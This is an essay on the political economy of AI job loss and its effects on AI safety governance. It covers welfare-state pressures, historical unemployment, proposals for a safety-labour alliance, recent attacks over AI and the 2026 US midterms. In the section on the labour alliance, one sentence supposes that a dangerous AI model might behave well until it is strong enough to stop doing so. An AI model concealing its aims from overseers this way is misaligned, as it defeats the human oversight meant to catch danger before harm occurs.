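Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, thinks governments need growth so badly that they will favour AI companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), he writes that rich countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution and can now barely afford them. He expects politicians who hope AI will fund welfare, and who also fear foreign rivals, to give AI developers their own, more lenient legal rules. Mass unemployment would raise welfare costs and so give politicians more reason to favour these companies.

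China's record supports only part of this. Beijing slowed its enterprise reforms in 1999 when protests spread and growth fell, so fear of unrest can outweigh the desire for efficiency. In the 2020s it held back robotaxis in Wuhan while pushing AI into almost every industry. A government can therefore protect visible jobs and still speed up the development of stronger models. That would be a poor outcome for safety, because officials can observe a robotaxi on the road much more easily than they can find out what a new general-purpose model can do.

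Leaders might also use unrest to take emergency powers. Bolivia's president declared a state of siege to stop the miners' march in 1986, but elections continued. Weimar Germany is the usual example. Unemployment there rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932, according to Liu. Chancellors governed largely by presidential decree from 1930, and Hitler took power in 1933, when unemployment was just over 30% by Dorrell's figures.

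Liu warns against a simple causal explanation of this history, since Germany also had severe budget problems and an already fragile political order. The United States had about 25% unemployment in 1933 and kept its elections, courts and free press. So mass unemployment seems most dangerous where the constitution already lets a leader govern without parliament. A collapse of democracy would also harm careful AI governance, which depends on people being able to publish bad news about a powerful technology without going to prison.

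### Workers whom employers no longer need

Carvalho's most serious worry is that ordinary people would lose their bargaining power. Employers and governments have always needed them to work, pay taxes and fight, which helped them win schools, pensions and votes. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, he argues, their owners would have no reason to keep those concessions or grant new ones such as a basic income. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome.

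Workers lose the power to strike when they lose their jobs, as coal miners in Fushun, China, found. The American workers who recently won limits on AI and automation had employers who still needed them. Screenwriters won limits on AI in their 2023 contract after nearly five months on strike. Dorrell reports that dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries but settled for protection against fully automated equipment.

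But displaced people found other ways to apply pressure. Argentina's unemployed blocked roads until the government gave them jobs, and China extended social insurance partly because laid-off workers might act together. Protest and voting work as long as soldiers and police are people who may refuse an order, and as long as votes count. Carvalho's scenario requires robots to replace police as well as clerks. That is still far off, so for now workers who lose their jobs would lose the leverage those jobs gave them but could still protest and vote.

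Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of scenarios in which people gradually lose control of society to AI. He points out that these scenarios include many feedback loops that make things worse and almost none in which people notice what is happening and resist. He expects the sharpest break to come from society's reaction to the prospect of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. His historical analogies illustrate this prediction but don't prove it, though the American elections of 2026 fit it quite well.

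### The case for an alliance with labour

Some people who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity want to ban research on it, at least for a time, but have struggled to find enough supporters. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose finding them among workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred were responding to three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argued that preventing small AI accidents might be a mistake, because accidents could frighten the public into supporting a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be harmed for this purpose. They also doubt that it would work, because a company can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault that it has fixed, and a huge one may come too late. A dangerous model may also behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to, in which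 case the first accident would be the fatal one.

Job loss avoids some of these problems. It is hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it gives unions, small firms and employers' organisations a reason to care about AI. Labour movements are also larger than AI safety groups and more used to working across borders. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that if enough people in enough countries were angry, governments could agree to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens jobs, which would also keep it below the level that threatens everyone's lives.

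They argue that a movement needs a sudden shock, because slow job loss gives governments time to make small concessions and may lead workers to blame themselves for failing to retrain. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that, in the short run, this might mean speeding up automation and opposing job protection, taxes on AI and a basic income, because these policies would soften the shock.

Past layoffs give little support to the idea that sudden job loss increases workers' political influence. German coal had been shrinking for forty years when its miners won a promise of no redundancies in 1997, which they could do because their union was still intact. East Germans suffered a much faster collapse and protested widely, but the Treuhand kept selling and closing firms. In China, most protests stayed within one factory and were about unpaid wages and pensions. Sudden job loss makes people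 angry, but it also breaks up the organisations that could turn that anger into political pressure.

Sterri and Skjelbred concede that rapid unemployment could make more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarians to power and raise the risk of war, but they argue that slowing automation would be worse in one respect. If a government banned companies from using AI but research continued, very capable models would pile up unused. When the ban eventually failed, employers would adopt them all at once, and both the unemployment and the danger would be greater.

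Another objection is that a workers' backlash would come too late, because a laboratory can build a dangerous model long before employers have installed it. One answer is that investors need to see revenue, so companies have to sell each generation of AI before they can afford the next. But investors also fund companies based on expected revenue. The economists who modelled the American economy to 2030 estimated that in 2026 people used AI for only about a tenth of the work it could already do. With a gap that wide, a laboratory could build several more generations of AI before the layoffs happen.

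Trust would be a problem for the allies too. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that nobody can lead workers against automation after helping to speed it up. They suggest that some safety advocates could speed up automation while others build the coalition. They wonder whether such a plan could stay secret, but union leaders can already read it in their paper. The plan would also harm workers, who could each lose more than a year's pay for an uncertain chance of a ban.

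### Where jobs and safety need different rules

A less drastic alliance would support workers and safety rules together, without making anyone's losses worse. It still has the problem that the AI systems that displace the most people are often not the most dangerous ones. Software that processes insurance claims could replace thousands of clerks without harming anyone else, while a model that helps someone design a biological weapon might not replace any workers.

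| Measure | Effect on job loss | Effect on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on each automated job | slows it | small, through lower AI revenue |
| Longer notice of layoffs | delays it | none |
| Safety tests before the release of the strongest models | small | direct |
| Delay in training the next model | none from models already in use | more time for safety research |
| Halt to new data centres | some delay | some delay, unless companies build elsewhere |

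Proposals to pace AI development mostly belong in the fourth row. If every leading company waited six months before training its next model, researchers would have more time to find out how to control it. But an insurer that was replacing its clerks with this year's model would keep doing so, and if employers really use only a tenth of what AI can do, they could keep cutting jobs for years without new models. A worker who supported the pause because she hoped it would save her job would have good reason to feel misled.

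Politicians who want to protect jobs usually try to restrict particular uses of AI. Dorrell reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has called for a ban on self-driving cars and lorries. Such a ban would help drivers but do almost nothing about the models that worry safety researchers.

Governments and companies can also win workers away from the alliance with money or job protection. Argentina's oil workers accepted severance, and the American dockworkers dropped their demand for a total ban when they got job protection. Such deals give workers some of the security they wanted, but safety advocates would lose their allies. Some compensation could even turn those allies into opponents. If citizens received shares in AI companies, as Bernie Sanders proposes, every delay in AI development would reduce the value of their shares.

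Leicht describes the resulting dilemma for safety advocates, who he says have three options. One is to ally with the people and industries that AI threatens. Safety advocates tried this when they sought the actors' union's support for California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Such an alliance brings voters, but it makes safety look like part of a campaign against technology and reduces advocates' access to a government friendly to AI companies.

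Their second option is to side with the AI industry, because both expect AI to transform the world for the better if nothing goes badly wrong. This worked best while the "tech right", the technology executives and investors allied with Donald Trump, had influence in Washington. The danger is that a backlash against AI could sweep away safety policy along with the industry.

They can also stay neutral and offer technical advice to both sides. Leicht thinks this suits politically easy measures better than difficult ones. A treaty or a slowdown needs politicians who will use their political capital on it, and they rarely do so for a cause that neither side regards as its own. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because one prominent group that picks a side can make the whole movement look partisan.

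Advocates could avoid part of the dilemma by being open about what each measure is for. A union might reasonably back safety tests in return for support on notice periods, as long as nobody tells its members that the tests will save their jobs.

### Violence over AI

A few people have already turned to violence. Prosecutors allege that in April 2026 a Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a fire on top of a metal gate. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the man was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and is charged with attempted murder. Days later, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards the same house, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026).

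In Indianapolis that month, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had backed a data centre in his district. Gibson said he found a note under the doormat that read "No data centers". The police gave no details of a suspect or motive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Job loss does not appear as a motive in any of these reports. The first suspect apparently feared extinction, and the note in Indianapolis was about a building. The reports therefore offer little support for the idea that unemployment leads to violence against AI companies, though unemployment has barely risen yet.

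Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, has tried to explain why AI might provoke more of it. Tech Policy Press summarises his three sources of grievance as the changing economy, the power of states and institutions, and damage to social and personal life. An "accountability gap" connects all three. When an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, or a company replaces a department with software, the people affected often can't find anyone who made the decision. He argues that their anger then turns to visible targets, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a data centre or the councillor who approved it. As famous people hire guards, attackers may turn to people with less protection.

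This can be true even though Javeline found that Russians who could not say whom to blame for their unpaid wages were less likely to protest, because mass protest requires many people to agree on a target and a lone attack does not. If blame for job loss from AI is spread widely, there could be fewer marches and more lone attackers, which would be worse for everyone, including displaced workers.

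Veilleux-Lepage notes that hundreds of millions of people have some grievance about AI, but fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over it. He claims only that grievance makes violence possible, and leaves open when or whether more will follow. Experts at a July event in Washington, where he also spoke, described a rapid rise in anti-technology extremism, according to The National (2026). With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether they are becoming more frequent or happened close together by chance.

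Opinions differ on how much the public would sympathize with people who attack AI executives. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* notes that many disillusioned young people saw the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare as a justified target. It predicts that many more will see AI executives that way, since young people keep hearing that AI is the reason they can't get a job.

Attacks could damage careful AI governance even if they remain rare. Companies might hide where they work and what they are building, and local officials might stop holding open meetings. Governments might also treat peaceful critics as suspects. The Lowy Institute warns against this and cites the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI as examples of genuine public concern. Veilleux-Lepage adds that such treatment could radicalise people by convincing them that lawful protest is useless.

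Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks an industry this large will face a backlash whatever it does and can only influence whether that backlash is lawful. He points out that the Luddites smashed machines when unions were illegal. On this view, a company that defeats every local vote and every bill increases the risk to its own staff.

### The 2026 elections

The lawful backlash was already strong in November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. On the same day, the side that wanted to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

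People disagree about how much AI affected the national result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local contests. The polls also appear to conflict. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of all the options. But Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

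Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. A voter who cares most about the cost of living gives one answer when a pollster asks what drove her vote. If the pollster goes through the issues one by one, she can call several of them major, including data centres that she thinks have raised her electricity bill. Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI. The Cygnal poll also found that voters wanted Democrats to crack down on several industries, including AI companies, data centres, health insurers and drug companies. Voters seem to hold strong views on AI without choosing a candidate because of them.

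The evidence on campaign money is similarly mixed. The jasmi.news essay reported from Washington that all the money was on one side of the AI debate and all the people on the other. But by Gage's figures, groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million on the elections, while groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million. The industry's side may have held money back, since its main network had received $75 million from its largest backers alone.

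*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans the AI industry's groups supported lost, including their biggest bet, a candidate in South Carolina. All 11 candidates the anti-industry groups campaigned against also lost. Politicians will notice both results, but the results prove little about AI because Republicans were losing almost everywhere that year.

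The data-centre votes are clearer evidence of opposition, but they make it look more widespread than it is, because measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have already organised. They also provide little evidence about job loss, since people may vote against a data centre because of electricity, water, noise or land. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek event that voters were less angry about any one thing AI had done than about a world that was changing faster and moving out of their control.

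Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, welcomes the votes as the start of a broader movement and quotes an analysis that found anti-technology or anti-data-centre advertisements by Democrats in more than 130 races. Local bans are a crude safety policy, because refusing a data centre does not test any model and the company may build in a country with weaker oversight. But Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. If that is right, the bans could still slow AI more than any law has so far.

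Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. On early counts, the Democrats would need support from about four Republican senators, and President Trump would have to sign the bill. This is one journalist's forecast, written the morning after an election, but it matters to the debate over whether to wait for mass unemployment. American unemployment was 4.1% in October, far below Hall's threshold for a backlash, and voters were already willing to see AI companies restrained. If a safety law passes in 2027, it will not have needed job losses to bring it about.

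Timing also affects how much job loss could later harm AI governance. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who want AI legislation to prepare for the period between the midterms and the next primaries, when candidates start competing for their parties' voters again. A testing agency that already has staff and legal powers can continue its work through an unemployment crisis, whereas creating one during the crisis would require the government's attention when the least is available.

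### Signs to watch and measures that serve both aims

The unemployment rate alone won't show whether job loss is helping or hurting careful AI governance. The table lists some earlier signs.

| What to watch | Sign of harm | Sign of help |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI testing agencies | falls in general budget cuts | stays stable while aid to workers grows |
| Union demands | only pay and severance | safety tests and protection for whistleblowers too |
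| New AI laws | protect a few visible jobs and exempt developers | cover the strongest models, whatever jobs they affect |
| Disputes over data centres | threats, and officials who stop meeting the public | votes, hearings and court cases |
| Relations between the US and China | each blames the other's AI for lost jobs | talks on limits continue |
| Emergency measures | leaders renew them without a vote | they end on a fixed date |

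Staffing at testing agencies is the easiest of these to follow because governments publish budgets every year, but union demands may change first. If dockworkers, actors and office staff ask only for money, Sterri and Skjelbred's coalition is not forming, even if those workers are angry.

Some measures would help both displaced workers and AI safety. Liu proposes that companies using AI-driven robots regularly report which model and version they run, who supplied it, where it works, which tasks it has taken over and how many hours people still spend on those tasks. Labour officials could use these reports to spot displacement before it turned into layoffs, and safety officials could use them to find every site that runs a model with a newly discovered fault. Similar records for office software would be harder to keep up to date, because a firm can switch models in an afternoon, but large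 employers could report once a quarter.

Liu would also set thresholds in advance. In his warehouse example, officials would start a review if the robots' working hours rose more than 20% in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fell more than 10%. He says these numbers are only illustrations. Crossing a threshold could lead to early notice for workers, retraining that the employer helps pay for, and money from an existing fund. Companies might adjust their figures to avoid crossing a threshold, so Liu wants outside checks and regular changes to the thresholds.

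Aid that starts automatically would also save ministers and legislators time, because they would not have to negotiate a rescue for each town or industry. The testing agency should have its own source of income, such as a fee on the companies whose models it tests, so that spending on aid cannot reduce its budget. The aid itself should not depend entirely on AI companies' profits, because the finance ministry would then lose revenue every time a regulator delayed a model.

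Sterri and Skjelbred could object that such aid makes a ban less likely, because people with a secure income are less angry. They may be right. But a government that withheld aid could not choose whom people blamed, and they might direct their anger at immigrants, a foreign country or a city councillor's home before they directed it at frontier AI research.
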